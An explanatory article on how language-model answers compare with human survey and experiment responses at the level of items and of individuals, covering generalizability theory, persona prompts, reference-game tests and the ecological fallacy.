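# Item-level and subject-level variation when language models are compared with human responses

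## What varies when people and models answer the same questions?

Answers to a set of questions vary from one question to the next (item-level variation) and from one respondent to the next (subject-level variation). Psychologists and educational testers have studied both for decades. The distinction has mattered more in practice since researchers began to use large language models, programs that predict how a text continues, in place of human respondents. A model's answers can match the human average on every question and still contain no information about who gave which answer. Proposed uses include filling in answers that survey participants never gave and simulating groups that are hard to recruit. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) reviewed 77 papers that propose, deploy or test models as stand-ins for people.

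### People by items

Suppose a town council asks residents how much they support three proposals, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 100 (completely). The proposals are to plant trees along the main street, close that street to cars on Sundays, and start charging for parking outside the library. Each proposal is an *item*, meaning one specific question, sentence or problem that someone responds to. Each resident is a *subject*, also called a "person", "participant" or "respondent". In a table with a row for each resident and a column for each proposal, each cell holds one answer.

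| | Item 1: trees | Item 2: car-free Sundays | Item 3: parking charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 90 | 70 | 30 |
| Person B | 70 | 70 | 10 |
| Person C | 90 | 30 | 10 |
| Person D | 70 | 30 | 30 |
| **Item mean** | **80** | **50** | **20** |

A *condition* is a group of items that share the property an experiment is testing. If the council wanted to know whether residents turn against proposals that disadvantage drivers, items 2 and 3 would form one condition, with an average of 35, and item 1 would form the other, with an average of 80. A serious experiment would use many items in each. Franke, Tsvilodub and Carcassi (2024), in *Bayesian Statistical Modeling with Predictors from LLMs*, give an example from memory research, where some participants rehearse a list of words and others do not. Rehearsal and no rehearsal are the conditions, and the words are the items. Some words are easier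 to remember than others, which is a nuisance to the experimenter, and the usual statistical models treat these differences as random offsets around the condition's average. A language model's predictions, however, always concern a particular string of text, and therefore a single item, so a prediction for a whole condition can only be obtained by averaging over items.

Real surveys mix response scales. Ahn and colleagues convert each answer x to a scale from 0 to 100 with the formula 100 × (x − a)/(b − a), where a and b are the lowest and highest possible answers, so a 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 becomes 66.7.

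Repeating the questions adds a third dimension to the table. If the council asks the same four residents the same three questions a month later, it gets a second sheet of twelve answers to lay behind the first.

### The response model

Generalizability theory, which Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam set out in a book in 1972, is the standard way to take such a table apart. Verhelst (2004), in *Generalizability Theory*, gives a plain account of it for language examiners. Each answer is a sum of five parts:

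answer = grand mean + item effect + person effect + person-by-item effect + occasion noise

For person p answering item i on occasion t, the same thing in symbols is

yₚᵢₜ = μ + τᵢ + θₚ + γₚᵢ + εₚᵢₜ

The grand mean μ is the average of all the answers, here 50. The item effects τ are +30, 0 and −30, and adding each to the grand mean gives the *item means* of 80, 50 and 20. Whatever separates one person's answer from the item mean is that person's *deviation*. Person A's deviations are +10, +20 and +10, which average +13.3. That average, so far as it is stable, is the *person effect* θ. Subtracting it from A's three deviations leaves −3.3, +6.7 and −3.3. The same arithmetic for all four people gives this:

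| | Average deviation | Left over, item 1 | Left over, item 2 | Left over, item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | +13.3 | −3.3 | +6.7 | −3.3 |
| Person B | 0 | −10 | +20 | −10 |
| Person C | −6.7 | +16.7 | −13.3 | −3.3 |
| Person D | −6.7 | −3.3 | −13.3 | +16.7 |

Each answer in the table is the sum of the overall average, the item's difference from it, the person's average deviation and a leftover. Person C's answer about the trees, for example, is 50 + 30 − 6.7 + 16.7 = 90. Person B is average overall but unusually keen on car-free Sundays. C and D have the same average deviation, yet they give the same answer to only one of the three questions. In sums of squares, differences between items account for three quarters of the variation in the table, differences between people's averages for a twelfth, and the leftovers for a sixth.

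Those person averages may not generalize to other proposals. The four residents' deviations on one item are uncorrelated with their deviations on any other. For example, of the two people who like the trees more than average, one is above the mean on car-free Sundays and the other is below it. A's lead of 13.3 points on these three proposals gives no reason to expect A to be above average on a fourth, and the usual analysis of variance would estimate the variance of person effects here as exactly zero. Verhelst distinguishes between treating the items as *fixed*, when only the questions asked are of interest, and treating them as a *random* sample from a larger universe of questions.

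The leftovers are harder to interpret. B's +20 on car-free Sundays may be a stable preference, which belongs to the *person-by-item effect* γ, or it may be *occasion noise* ε, because B was in a good mood or misread the question. As Verhelst explains, a single set of answers yields only the sum of the two, so separating them takes a second set. If B answers 70 again a month later, the evidence favours a stable preference; if B answers 45, some of the original enthusiasm was noise. If all four residents repeated their first answers exactly, occasion noise would be zero and the leftovers in the table would be pure person-by-item effects.

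Huebner and Lucht (2019), in *Generalizability Theory in R*, analyse an invented data set with six people, four items and two occasions. The person-by-item interaction accounts for 9.8 per cent of the variance and the residual for 10.6 per cent. With only one occasion, the two could not be separated. Ahn and colleagues add two terms to the model for repeated answers, one for shifts in a person's general level between occasions and one for shifts in an item's average. They count the first as noise.

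A respondent has to answer the same question more than once to show how much their answers vary. Verhelst imagines young musicians who each play a set of pieces before a jury. If a player stumbles once in the Brahms, every juror will probably mark that performance down. Only a second performance, not more jurors, would reveal that the player usually gets it right.

The person effect is also ambiguous, and repeating the questions does not resolve this. In an example from *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations* (2024), two viewers rate the same three images 1, 2, 3 and 5, 6, 7. The pattern is identical, but the second viewer's ratings are all four points higher. That viewer may get more pleasure from all three pictures, or may just favour the upper end of the scale. For this reason, *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* (2024)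 counts only the interaction between listener and voice as personal taste and leaves out the listener's general level. *Warm, lively, rough?* (2020), on agreement about artworks, describes two indices of private taste, one that includes the general level and one that excludes it, and takes no strong view on which is better. Similarly, Person A may support all three proposals more than the neighbours do, or may just like high numbers.

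### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a score for every token that could come next. To turn these token scores into a multiple-choice answer, researchers need a score for each option. Franke and colleagues average the log-probabilities of the option's tokens, each computed given the prompt and the option's earlier tokens. They use the average rather than the sum because the sum penalises long options.

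The softmax function then turns scores into probabilities. For option k with score Sₖ,

Pₖ = exp(Sₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over all the options and T is the *softmax temperature*. Take the question about car-free Sundays, cut down to three possible answers, 70, 50 and 30, and suppose a model scores them −1, −2 and −3. At T = 1 the probabilities are 67, 24 and 9 per cent. At T = 2 they flatten to 51, 31 and 19 (rounded), and at T = 0.5 they sharpen to 87, 12 and 2. As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the top-scoring option. As T grows without limit, the three options approach a third each. The ranking of the options never changes. Some researchers write the formula with α = 1/T, so that a high α means a low temperature. (Verhelst uses α for the person effect, which has nothing to do with this.)

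A researcher with access to the scores can read the whole distribution directly, as Franke and colleagues did, and choose T afterwards to suit the human data. The alternative is *sampling*, in which the software draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Each run yields one answer, so the researcher has to ask many times to estimate the distribution. Many systems also discard the least likely tokens before drawing, a setting known as top-p or nucleus sampling. At temperature zero the software always takes the top-scoring token, so asking again adds little or nothing.

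Given one of the council's questions and no description of a respondent, a model yields one distribution of answers. The questions on car-free Sundays, trees and the parking charge therefore yield three distributions, one for each column of the table, but no rows. Four draws from each distribution would fill the twelve cells and could look just like a survey, but draws in the same row are no more related than draws in different rows. Shuffling the draws within a column would lose no information, whereas shuffling a column of the residents' answers would attribute B's enthusiasm for car-free Sundays to somebody else.

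In the response model, the single prompted language model supplies a grand mean, item effects and random scatter, but nothing corresponding to θ or γ. Franke and colleagues write that language models "predict item-level variation, but not subject-level variation". They allow that the scatter from softmax temperature might be treated as an analogue of differences between people, but they doubt that it is a good one.

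A partial exception occurs when a researcher puts the whole questionnaire into one continuous exchange. Each sampled answer then becomes part of the text on which the next answer depends, so the answers within a run can be consistent with one another. Together they resemble one respondent's row in a data table, though they don't represent any particular person.

### What a persona prompt adds

To make each row of model answers correspond to a person, researchers use a *persona prompt*, in which they describe a person and ask the model to answer as that person. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, used a typical layout: a fixed instruction to answer strictly from the persona, the persona text, the question with its response options, and directions for formatting the reply. The persona may be a few demographic facts or a participant's full record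 from earlier surveys. A *simulated respondent* is a model run that a researcher treats as one person, and it is a *digital twin* when the persona comes from one real person's data. Zhang and Ma built many of their digital twins from Twin-2K-500, a public data set covering 2,058 participants in the United States.

The persona changes only the text on which the scores depend, which is enough to give every combination of person and item its own distribution. A description might raise a simulated resident's answers to all three proposals, which would act like a person effect. Or it might mention that the resident cycles everywhere and owns no car, which could raise the answer on car-free Sundays without changing the answer on trees. That would act like a person-by-item effect. Ahn and colleagues point out that a persona can help with person-by-item effects only where its content is relevant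 to the item. Their example is someone who likes jazz more and cilantro less than most people do. A general description of that person may easily mention neither.

A persona prompt can also imply more than the researcher wrote. Zhang and Ma warn that describing someone as 65 years old may shift the model's answers towards those of a person who is retired or in a certain state of health, because these traits occur together with that age in the model's training text. Persona prompts therefore let simulated respondents differ, but data are needed to show whether they differ in the way the matching real people do.

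### Two meanings of "item-level"

The literature uses "item-level" in two easily confused senses. Franke and colleagues test item-level predictions by asking whether the model's predictions vary from item to item as the human answers do. Zhang and Ma's item-level correlation is between real and simulated answers across people on a single task. They contrast it with a "participant-profile" correlation, which is calculated across items for a single person.

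The two senses of "item-level" give very different results on the council's table. Suppose a predictor gives everybody the item mean: 80 for the trees, 50 for car-free Sundays and 20 for the parking charge. This *item-mean baseline* uses no information about individuals. Its item-level predictions are perfect in the first sense, but its item-level correlation is undefined in the second, because it predicts the same value for all four people on each item. Less ambiguous names are *across-people correlation*, for one item over many people, and *across-items correlation*, for one person over many items.

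Ahn and colleagues distinguish three levels of agreement. Predictions have *item-mean fidelity* when their mean for each item matches the human mean, as the baseline's do. *Distributional fidelity* also requires the predictions for an item to have the same spread and shape as the human answers. The baseline fails there because its predictions have no spread. *Individual fidelity* further requires each simulated respondent to deviate from the item mean as the matched real person does. A set of predictions can satisfy the first two and fail the third completely. Suppose A, B, C and D answer the question about car-free Sundays with 70, 70, 30 and 30, and their digital twins answer with 30, 30, 70 and 70. The mean is 50 in both cases and the distributions are identical, but each twin's answer is wrong by 40 points and the across-people correlation is −1.

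## Does a model that fits the average also fit each item?

A model can correctly predict the average for a condition and still be wrong about most items in that condition if its errors cancel out. Benchmark results usually hide this because they give one accuracy figure for a large collection of items. In a small experiment, Franke and colleagues tested predictions for both condition averages and individual items against the same human data.

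### The reference game

The task was a reference game, which linguists use to study how people read more into words than their literal meaning. Two players see the same three objects. In the *production* condition, the participant chooses one word to direct a friend to a particular object. One item described a blue triangle with spades, a blue circle with stripes and a blue triangle with stripes, and the participant had to pick out the blue circle using "spades", "stripes", "circle" or "triangle". "Circle" is the *target*, because it fits only that object. "Stripes" is the *competitor*, because it is true of the blue circle but also of one of the triangles. The other two words are *distractors*, which are false of the blue circle.

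In the *interpretation* condition, the friend has chosen the word and the participant has to work out which object it refers to. Suppose the objects are a green circle with dots, a green circle with spades and a green hexagon with dots, and the word is "circle". Both circles fit, but a friend who meant the one with spades could have said "spades", which fits nothing else. The circle with dots is therefore the better guess and counts as the target. The other circle is the competitor and the hexagon is the distractor.

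Franke and colleagues generated 100 items with this logical structure, varying only the colours, shapes and textures and the order of the objects and words. Each of the 302 participants, all native English speakers, answered two production items and then two interpretation items. This gave 604 answers per condition, or about six per item.

Participants chose the target more often in production than in interpretation. They also chose distractors fairly often, although every distractor was plainly false. Qing and Franke ran a similar game with pictures in 2015 and got no distractor answers in production and almost none in interpretation, so the text-only format probably made the task harder or duller.

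### The rival theory and the test of fit

Franke and colleagues compared language models with the Rational Speech Act model, a theory of communication that Frank and Goodman published in 2012. It starts from an imaginary literal listener who picks at random among the objects that a word fits. On hearing "circle", this listener would find the blue circle every time, and on hearing "stripes", half the time. The speaker chooses between words in proportion to these success rates, each raised to the power α:

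P(word) ∝ (literal listener's chance of picking the right object)^α

At α = 1 the odds are 1 to ½, so the speaker says "circle" with probability 2/3 and "stripes" with probability 1/3. A higher α favours the more informative word more strongly, and the value that best fits the production data, about 3.1, gives roughly 90 to 10. (Mathematically this is the softmax function again, with the logarithm of the success rate as the score and α = 1/T.)

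The theory predicts interpretation by applying Bayes' rule to the speaker's choice of words. At α = 1, a speaker who means the green circle with dots says "circle" half the time, since "dots" would be no clearer. A speaker who means the circle with spades says "circle" only a third of the time. A listener who hears "circle" should therefore favor the circle with dots over the one with spades by ½ to ⅓, or 60 to 40.

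The theory gives distractors a probability of zero, so a single distractor answer would refute it. The usual remedy is a second parameter, ε, for the probability that a participant guesses at random:

P(answer) = (1 − ε) × P(answer according to the theory) + ε/3

The estimates of ε were 0.12 in production and 0.14 in interpretation.

Franke and colleagues tested whether a model fits with a *posterior predictive check*. They estimated α and ε from the human answers, then simulated many data sets of the same size from the fitted model. The predictive p-value is the share of simulated data sets that are at least as improbable under the model as the real one. A value near 0.5 means the real data look like typical output of the model. A value near zero means the model almost never generates data that fit it as badly as the human answers do. Franke and colleagues flagged values below 0.05 as failures.

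### GPT-3.5, item by item

The first language model in the comparison was a 2023 version of GPT-3.5. Its prompt contained the text that participants read, plus the list of possible answers. Franke and colleagues applied the softmax function to its scores for the options and added the same allowance for guessing. All the items in a condition shared one α and one ε.

GPT-3.5 failed at the item level, with predictive p-values of 0.00 in both conditions. Its predicted probability of a target answer varied widely between items, especially in production, where its scores sometimes clearly favoured a different option. Human answers also varied between items, but Franke and colleagues plotted them against the model's predictions and found no visible relation. The estimates of α, 0.51 and 0.66, correspond to temperatures of about 2 and 1.5, so the fitting had already flattened GPT-3.5's predictions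 a good deal, but they were still too extreme for some items.

The Rational Speech Act model passed the same test, with p-values of 0.29 in production and 0.21 in interpretation, even though it gives every item within a condition the same probabilities. In this experiment, predicting no differences between items worked better than using GPT-3.5's item-level predictions.

### Three ways to average over items

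To turn GPT-3.5's item scores into a prediction for a whole condition, Franke and colleagues tried three rules:

- **Average scores:** average each option's score over the items, then apply softmax.
- **Average probabilities:** apply softmax to each item, then average the probabilities.
- **Average winner-takes-all:** give the top-scoring option on each item a probability of 1, work out the share of items that each option wins, raise the shares to the power α and rescale them to add up to 1.

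These sound like minor variants, but they can give quite different answers. Take two items and only two options. On item A the target has a log-score of −1 and the competitor −2. On item B the target has −4 and the competitor −1. With α = 1, the rules give this:

| Rule | Item A | Item B | Predicted share of target answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average scores | −1 against −2 | −4 against −1 | 0.27 (from means of −2.5 and −1.5) |
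| Average probabilities | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Average winner-takes-all | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

The target wins narrowly on A and loses heavily on B. The size of the loss has its full effect when the scores are averaged first, less effect once softmax has converted it to a probability, and no effect under winner-takes-all. Changing α does not make the three rules agree. At α = 2, the first prediction falls to 0.12, the second rises to 0.44 and the third stays at 0.50.

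Benchmark accuracy is winner-takes-all with α = 1. Franke and colleagues give an example of how it can mislead. Suppose the correct option is barely ahead on 80 per cent of the items and far behind on the rest. Benchmark accuracy is then 80 per cent, but a user who samples answers at a temperature of 1 will get the correct one only about 40 per cent of the time.

Franke and colleagues then repeated the whole analysis with six Llama 2 models from Meta, a base version and a chat-tuned version at each of three sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters). The table gives predictive p-values for GPT-3.5 and the number of Llama 2 models that passed.

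| Method | GPT-3.5, production | GPT-3.5, interpretation | Llama 2, production | Llama 2, interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average scores | 0.49 | 0.00 | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Average probabilities | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Average winner-takes-all | 0.48 | 0.50 | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| No averaging (item by item) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

For GPT-3.5, every rule fitted the production data, but only winner-takes-all fitted the interpretation data. The other two rules predicted too many target answers and too few competitor answers. Franke and colleagues conclude that winner-takes-all is the most successful rule overall. Among the Llama 2 models, averaging the scores passed just as often, but only winner-takes-all fitted both conditions for the same model. It did so for GPT-3.5 and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model.

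Even that success depended partly on raising the share of items won to a fitted power (α). With GPT-3.5, the raw share was about right for production (α = 1.04), but interpretation required a power of 0.43. In the five Llama 2 models that passed on production, the estimated powers ran from 2.7 to 14.7, so the raw shares were much too even without the adjustment.

Passing at the condition level is also easy, because there are only three response categories to match. With two adjustable parameters, the Rational Speech Act model can reproduce almost any result in which targets are at least as common as competitors, and competitors at least as common as distractors. Franke and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the winner-takes-all rule has the same weakness. They rely on prior assumptions about plausible parameter values to rule out some possibilities.

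Winner-takes-all also wrongly implies that everybody gives the same answer to an item. If the target wins 80 of 100 items, everybody should choose it on those 80 and nobody should on the other 20. Real participants disagree about the same item, and the item-level estimates of α were nowhere near the infinite value that corresponds to winner-takes-all. The average can still be right, because the target gets 80 per cent of answers whether everybody chooses it on 80 per cent of items or 80 per cent of people choose it on every item. This is why Franke and colleagues call the fit "right for the wrong reasons". The fit would not hold if the items changed. On a test made up only of the 20 items that the target lost, the rule would predict no target answers, and there is no reason to expect people to behave like that.

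### Is one small task enough?

With only six answers per item, chance easily explains why five people might choose the target on one item and four on another. The Rational Speech Act model's success is therefore weak evidence that people respond to all the items alike.

GPT-3.5's failure is harder to explain by the small number of answers per item, because the simulated data sets in the predictive check have equally few and so already include that noise. A few answers are also enough to refute a confident wrong prediction. If the target had a 10 per cent chance of being chosen on some item, five or more of six people would choose it only about once in 18,000 tries.

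Franke and colleagues deliberately kept their experiment small in scope, and it cannot show whether the same failure occurs with other tasks. Larger data sets existed for sentence completion, where people supply the last word of a sentence. Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang (2024), in *Large-scale cloze evaluation*, used 3,085 sentences with at least 100 human answers each. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a …", the most common human answer was "hive", while GPT-2's top prediction was "bee". The models usually gave human answers far too little probability, and human and model probabilities matched poorly for individual sentences. Larger models ranked the human answers somewhat better, but the rank correlation stayed below 0.5. The mismatch persisted even with more answers per item, although the models were small and old even in 2024, with at most 2.8 billion parameters.

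Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, used about 60 answers per item and somewhat newer models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. In their first experiment, Italian speakers saw a real word, such as *alcolismo* (alcoholism), and chose which of two invented words, such as *enfi* and *mavinchi*, was closer to it in meaning. When Chen and colleagues split the participants into random halves, the item averages of the two halves correlated at 0.85, after a standard correction for the smaller samples. The average answers therefore differed reliably between items, and a model could in principle predict those differences.

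The models agreed with individual participants' choices between 49 and 59 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50, and only one of the ten combinations of model and prompt was reliably above chance. The highest achievable score was well below 100 per cent, because a typical item split participants about 70 to 30. But fastText, a much simpler program that compares the letter sequences in words, reached 66 per cent. In a second experiment, the answer options were real words and the item averages were even more reliable, at 0.90. Four of the five models beat chance with at least one prompt, and the best, GPT-4o, reached 60 per cent against 58 for fastText. So the fit to individual items depended heavily on whether the options were familiar words.

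A model's responses can also vary reliably between items for reasons unrelated to the task. In *Consistency Without Alignment*, Huynh (2026) had seven models play a game related to the reference game, hinting at a hidden pair of objects by choosing from a fixed menu. Huynh scored each model in three ways, and in all 21 cases its choices depended reliably on the item. In eight of those cases, however, the choices were statistically indistinguishable from random ones in how well they described the hidden pair or singled it out. Huynh has not yet collected human answers, so the study does not measure agreement with people. It does suggest one way GPT-3.5 might have gone wrong, by responding consistently to features such as word order that have little to do with the game.

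### Are the same questions hard for models and people?

Exams offer many more items, often with hundreds of human answers to each. He-Yueya, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Psychometric Alignment*, proposed a measure of item-level agreement for this kind of data. It uses item response theory, in which each person has an ability θ and each item a difficulty b:

P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

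A person whose ability equals the item's difficulty has an even chance of answering correctly. He-Yueya and colleagues estimate the difficulties once from people's answers and once from the answers of a group of model runs. *Psychometric alignment* is the correlation between the two sets of difficulties. Because ability is a separate parameter, models that are much better than people at the test can still align perfectly with them if the same questions are relatively hard for both. In simulations with 200 people in each group, the estimated difficulties correlated at about 0.95 when the groups differed in ability but had the same item difficulties. Swapping difficulties in one group so that 10 of the 50 items differed between the groups lowered the correlation to 0.81.

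He-Yueya and colleagues also showed that matching total scores does not guarantee matching item difficulties. They took schoolchildren's answers to 50 maths questions and shuffled each child's right and wrong answers among the questions. This left every child's score, and so the distribution of scores, unchanged, but the item difficulties before and after shuffling correlated at only 0.07.

Two groups of real children correlated at 0.93 on these questions. A mixture of ten open models did not align strongly with the children. Prompts that described individual pupils improved the match, and the best correlation was 0.58, reached by both GPT-3.5 and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. GPT-4 reached only 0.20. On toddlers' vocabulary, the best prompted model reached 0.61, compared with 0.97 between groups of people. On Spanish words for English-speaking learners, the figures were 0.43 and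 0.74. Smaller models often did better than larger ones, but the best result on toddlers' vocabulary came from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, asked a similar question of 18 open models, using 1,053 questions from American school tests and Cambridge English exams. They gave the models an advantage by choosing the temperature for each group of questions to match the same human answers they then used for the evaluation. In the best group, intermediate English reading, the correlation between a model's probability for the correct answer and the share of people who got it right ranged from 0.32 to 0.56. Correlations were lower in most other groups. On some history questions for nine- and ten-year-olds, certain models were more confident when the question was harder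 for the children.

Säuberli and colleagues included a baseline that, like the Rational Speech Act model, gives the correct answer the same probability on every question. Only a few very large models matched the human distributions of answers significantly better than this baseline, and only in the intermediate reading group.

More capable models still match human difficulty poorly from item to item. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models, up to GPT-5, on a medical licensing exam, a Cambridge reading test and both parts of the SAT, the American college admission test. First they showed the models each question with its answer and asked how difficult it would be. GPT-5's estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.34 with real difficulty, below the 0.44 of the older GPT-4.1. Then they treated the 21 models as a class of students and calculated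 each question's difficulty from the models' right and wrong answers. These difficulties had correlations with human difficulty ranging from 0.13 on the medical exam to 0.39 on SAT maths.

Of the third of the medical exam's questions that people found hardest, seven in ten were answered correctly by more than 90 per cent of the models. When nearly every model gets a question right, the models' answers give almost no information about how hard it is for people. Asking the models to answer like a weak student typically changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point.

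More specific instructions can bring a model's item difficulties much closer to human ones, at least on a suitable test. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, used 15 fraction problems that 536 schoolchildren had answered. They listed five skills the problems require, such as borrowing from a whole number, and told the model which ones each simulated pupil had mastered. Without these profiles, item difficulties from Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash in reasoning mode had a rank correlation of 0.24 with the human ones. The correlation rose to 0.86 when skills were assigned at random, and to 0.90 when the simulated pupils had the same combinations of skills, in the same proportions, as the real children.

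This is a large improvement, and the 0.86 needed no data on how common each skill was. But 15 items are few for a correlation, and they come from a test designed around this kind of skill. The number of listed skills a problem requires may largely determine how hard it is relative to the others, and few surveys or psychology experiments come with such a list. The proportions used to get the 0.90 also came from the answers of the same children whose item difficulties the model was supposed to recover.

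### Newer models on everyday judgements

Questions outside exams often have no correct answer. In *Using LLMs for experimental stimulus pretests in linguistics* (2025), Lang, Kretzschmar and Hansen asked people and models whether German noun phrases suggest a man, a woman or neither. They collected 33 human answers and 33 runs of each model for each of 116 phrases. GPT-4o's majority labels agreed reasonably well with the human ones, but it gave most phrases the same label in all 33 runs, while people were unanimous about only two, the German words for "gangster" and "living being". Much of this contrast arises because Lang and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which suppresses variation between runs. Their study supports using GPT-4o to find the majority label, but it is not a fair test of whether the model's probabilities match the human split on each phrase.

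The main evidence that newer models capture some item-level differences comes from Studdiford and Lupyan's *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026). They gave 142 people and 46 models 433 short problems about everyday events, such as whether soup on a table gets warmer or colder when someone turns on the stove. The problems fell into 11 categories, each with two ways of asking, for 22 combinations. Across these combinations, human accuracy correlated at 0.89 with the scores of gemma-4-12b, a fairly small open model.

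That figure concerns conditions. Agreement on individual problems within the same combination was only moderate, but it appeared across the 42 open models and remained after Studdiford and Lupyan controlled for word-sequence frequency and text predictability. In 15 of the 22 combinations, gemma-4-12b predicted one participant's answers about as well as the average of the other participants did. With only about 20 problems in each combination, though, the comparison could easily miss a modest human advantage.

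Studdiford and Lupyan then changed single words in ways that should not affect the answer. When coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, 79 per cent of people correctly answered that the coffee gets colder. When the coffee was replaced with stew, fewer than 1 per cent answered correctly. In the reference game, a change like this would count only as a change of item. Gemma-4-12b's scores on 96 such variants correlated with human accuracy at 0.40, so the model captured some of the effect but missed most of it.

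GPT-3.5's complete failure in the reference game therefore does not generalize to all newer models. But the models that solve the most problems are not the best at predicting people's answers. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 solved 90 and 87 per cent of Studdiford and Lupyan's original problems, compared with 71 per cent for people and 61 per cent for gemma-4-12b. Yet the set of problems that gemma-4-12b got right was more like people's, because the other two models avoided mistakes that people often make.

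## How can averages agree when the individuals do not?

Most tests of item-level agreement, including Studdiford and Lupyan's, compare a model's prediction for an item with the average answer of many people. An average can differ from every answer that went into it. In the council's survey, the item mean for the trees is 80, but the four residents answered 90, 70, 90 and 70. Nobody gave the average answer on the other two proposals either, so the item-mean baseline matches none of the twelve answers.

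### What averaging removes

The item means in the council's table lie 30, 0 and 30 points from the grand mean, so their variance, the average of the squared distances, is 600. The variance between people is the average squared deviation from the item mean. It is 100 for the trees, 400 for car-free Sundays and 100 for the parking charge, which average 200.

Suppose the council polls n people from a large town with the same variances and averages their answers to each item. Positive and negative deviations partly cancel, so the average of n answers varies around the true item mean with a variance of only 200/n. That is 200 for one person and 2 for a hundred. The variance of 600 between items stays the same however many people the council polls. Over many items of this kind, the correlation between the n-person averages and the true item means is

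r = √(600 / (600 + 200/n))

This gives 0.87 for one person and 0.998 for a hundred.

Much deeper disagreement would hardly change the second figure. If everybody in another town answered either 0 or 100 and the item means were the same, 80 per cent of residents would give the trees 100, half would give car-free Sundays 100, and 20 per cent would give the parking charge 100. The variance between people would be 1,900, the most the scale allows with these item means.

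| People averaged | First town (variance 200) | Polarised town (variance 1,900) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.98 |

If the council averaged a hundred answers per item, a predictor based only on the item means would do almost equally well in both towns. Averaging removes differences between people before the item means are correlated, and a larger sample removes more of them. The average answers in Chen and colleagues' first experiment could therefore be so reliable even though people disagreed about a typical item.

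If the same people answer every item, person effects do not change the correlation, even in a small sample. Someone who scores everything 10 points higher than their neighbours raises all the averages equally. Averaging also removes stable preferences along with occasion noise, so Person B's enthusiasm for car-free Sundays disappears from the average even if it lasts.

### Robinson's regions

Sociologists met a version of this problem early because they often had figures for districts but not for the people living in them. In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), Robinson used the 1930 United States census to compare correlations for areas with correlations for individuals. He correlated the percentage of people in each area who were illiterate with the percentage who were Black, and then with the percentage born abroad. He also calculated the same correlations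 for individuals.

| Correlation of illiteracy with | Nine regions | 48 states | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.946 | 0.773 | 0.203 |
| Being born abroad | −0.619 | −0.526 | 0.118 |

In the second row even the sign changes. About 10 per cent of people born abroad were illiterate, compared with 3 per cent of those born in the country. But immigrants tended to settle where the native-born population was more literate, so regions with many immigrants had less illiteracy. (Te Grotenhuis, Eisinga and Subramanian found in 2011 that Robinson had used the wrong state-level data. The corrected figure for the states is −0.46, and the reversal remains.)

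Group totals cannot be used to work out how two traits are related among individuals, because they don't show which people have both. New England had 6,702,000 people aged ten and over, of whom 76,000 were Black and 244,000 were illiterate. Those totals would be the same whether all or none of the 76,000 could read. About 4,000 of them were illiterate, a count that requires data on both race and literacy for each person.

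Robinson also worked out how the two kinds of correlation are related. Rearranged, his equation is

individual correlation = η₁η₂ × group correlation + √(1 − η₁²) √(1 − η₂²) × within-group correlation

where η₁² and η₂² are the shares of each variable's variance that lie between groups. If groups account for 5 per cent of the variance in both variables, the first weight is 0.05 and the second is 0.95. Even a group correlation of 0.9 then adds only 0.045 to the individual correlation.

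The equation also applies to comparisons with language models. Here the groups are items, and the two variables are people's answers and the answers of their digital twins. The group correlation becomes the correlation of item means, and the within-group correlation becomes the correlation across people, averaged over items. The correlation of item means can be perfect while the average correlation across people is anything from −1 to 1.

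### Smooth curves from sudden learners

Averages can also misrepresent how a process unfolds. In a discussion of how people and animals learn categories, *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* cites Estes's 1956 warning that an average learning curve could come from an infinite variety of individual curves.

The textbook chapter *Combining Information from Multiple Participants* illustrates the warning with 100 simulated learners who practise a task for 120 trials. Each starts at chance (50 per cent correct) and stays there for a while before improving quickly and steadily. The learners improve at similar rates but begin improving at very different times, one almost at once and another after 80 trials. Their average rises smoothly from the start, although no learner improves that way. The height of the curve at any given trial mostly reflects how many learners have started to improve. The simulation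 imitates a 1953 experiment in which Hayes trained rats to distinguish levels of brightness and got nearly identical results.

The problem still affects research on human memory. Recall averaged over participants improves gradually as a list is repeated, and many have concluded that each person's memory strengthens gradually too. *Revisiting Hebb*, a review of this research, points out that the conclusion does not follow.

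Estes also worked out that a curve keeps its shape when averaged if each of its parameters stands alone or multiplies something that depends only on the trial number. Straight lines and quadratic curves meet this condition, but exponential curves with different rates do not. Suppose one learner makes 100 errors on the first day and halves them daily, giving 100, 50 and 25, while another reduces them by a tenth each day, giving 100, 90 and 81. The averages are 100, 70 and 53. Each learner's errors fall by a constant percentage, but the average falls by 30 per cent and then by about 24 per cent.

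Averaging has misled researchers about people as well as rats. For years, psychologists described the effect of practice with a power function, in which the percentage improvement per trial shrinks over time. In 2000, Heathcote and colleagues found that exponential curves fitted individual learners better, and they attributed the power function's popularity to averaged data.

### Galton's ox

In 1906, visitors to a livestock show in England competed to guess the weight of an ox. Francis Galton found that their guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, exactly the right weight. McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023), in *Psychology Is a Property of Persons, Not Averages or Distributions*, ask whether it is fair to say that people judged the weight perfectly. The guesses ranged from under 1,000 to over 1,400 pounds, and only one person guessed 1,197.

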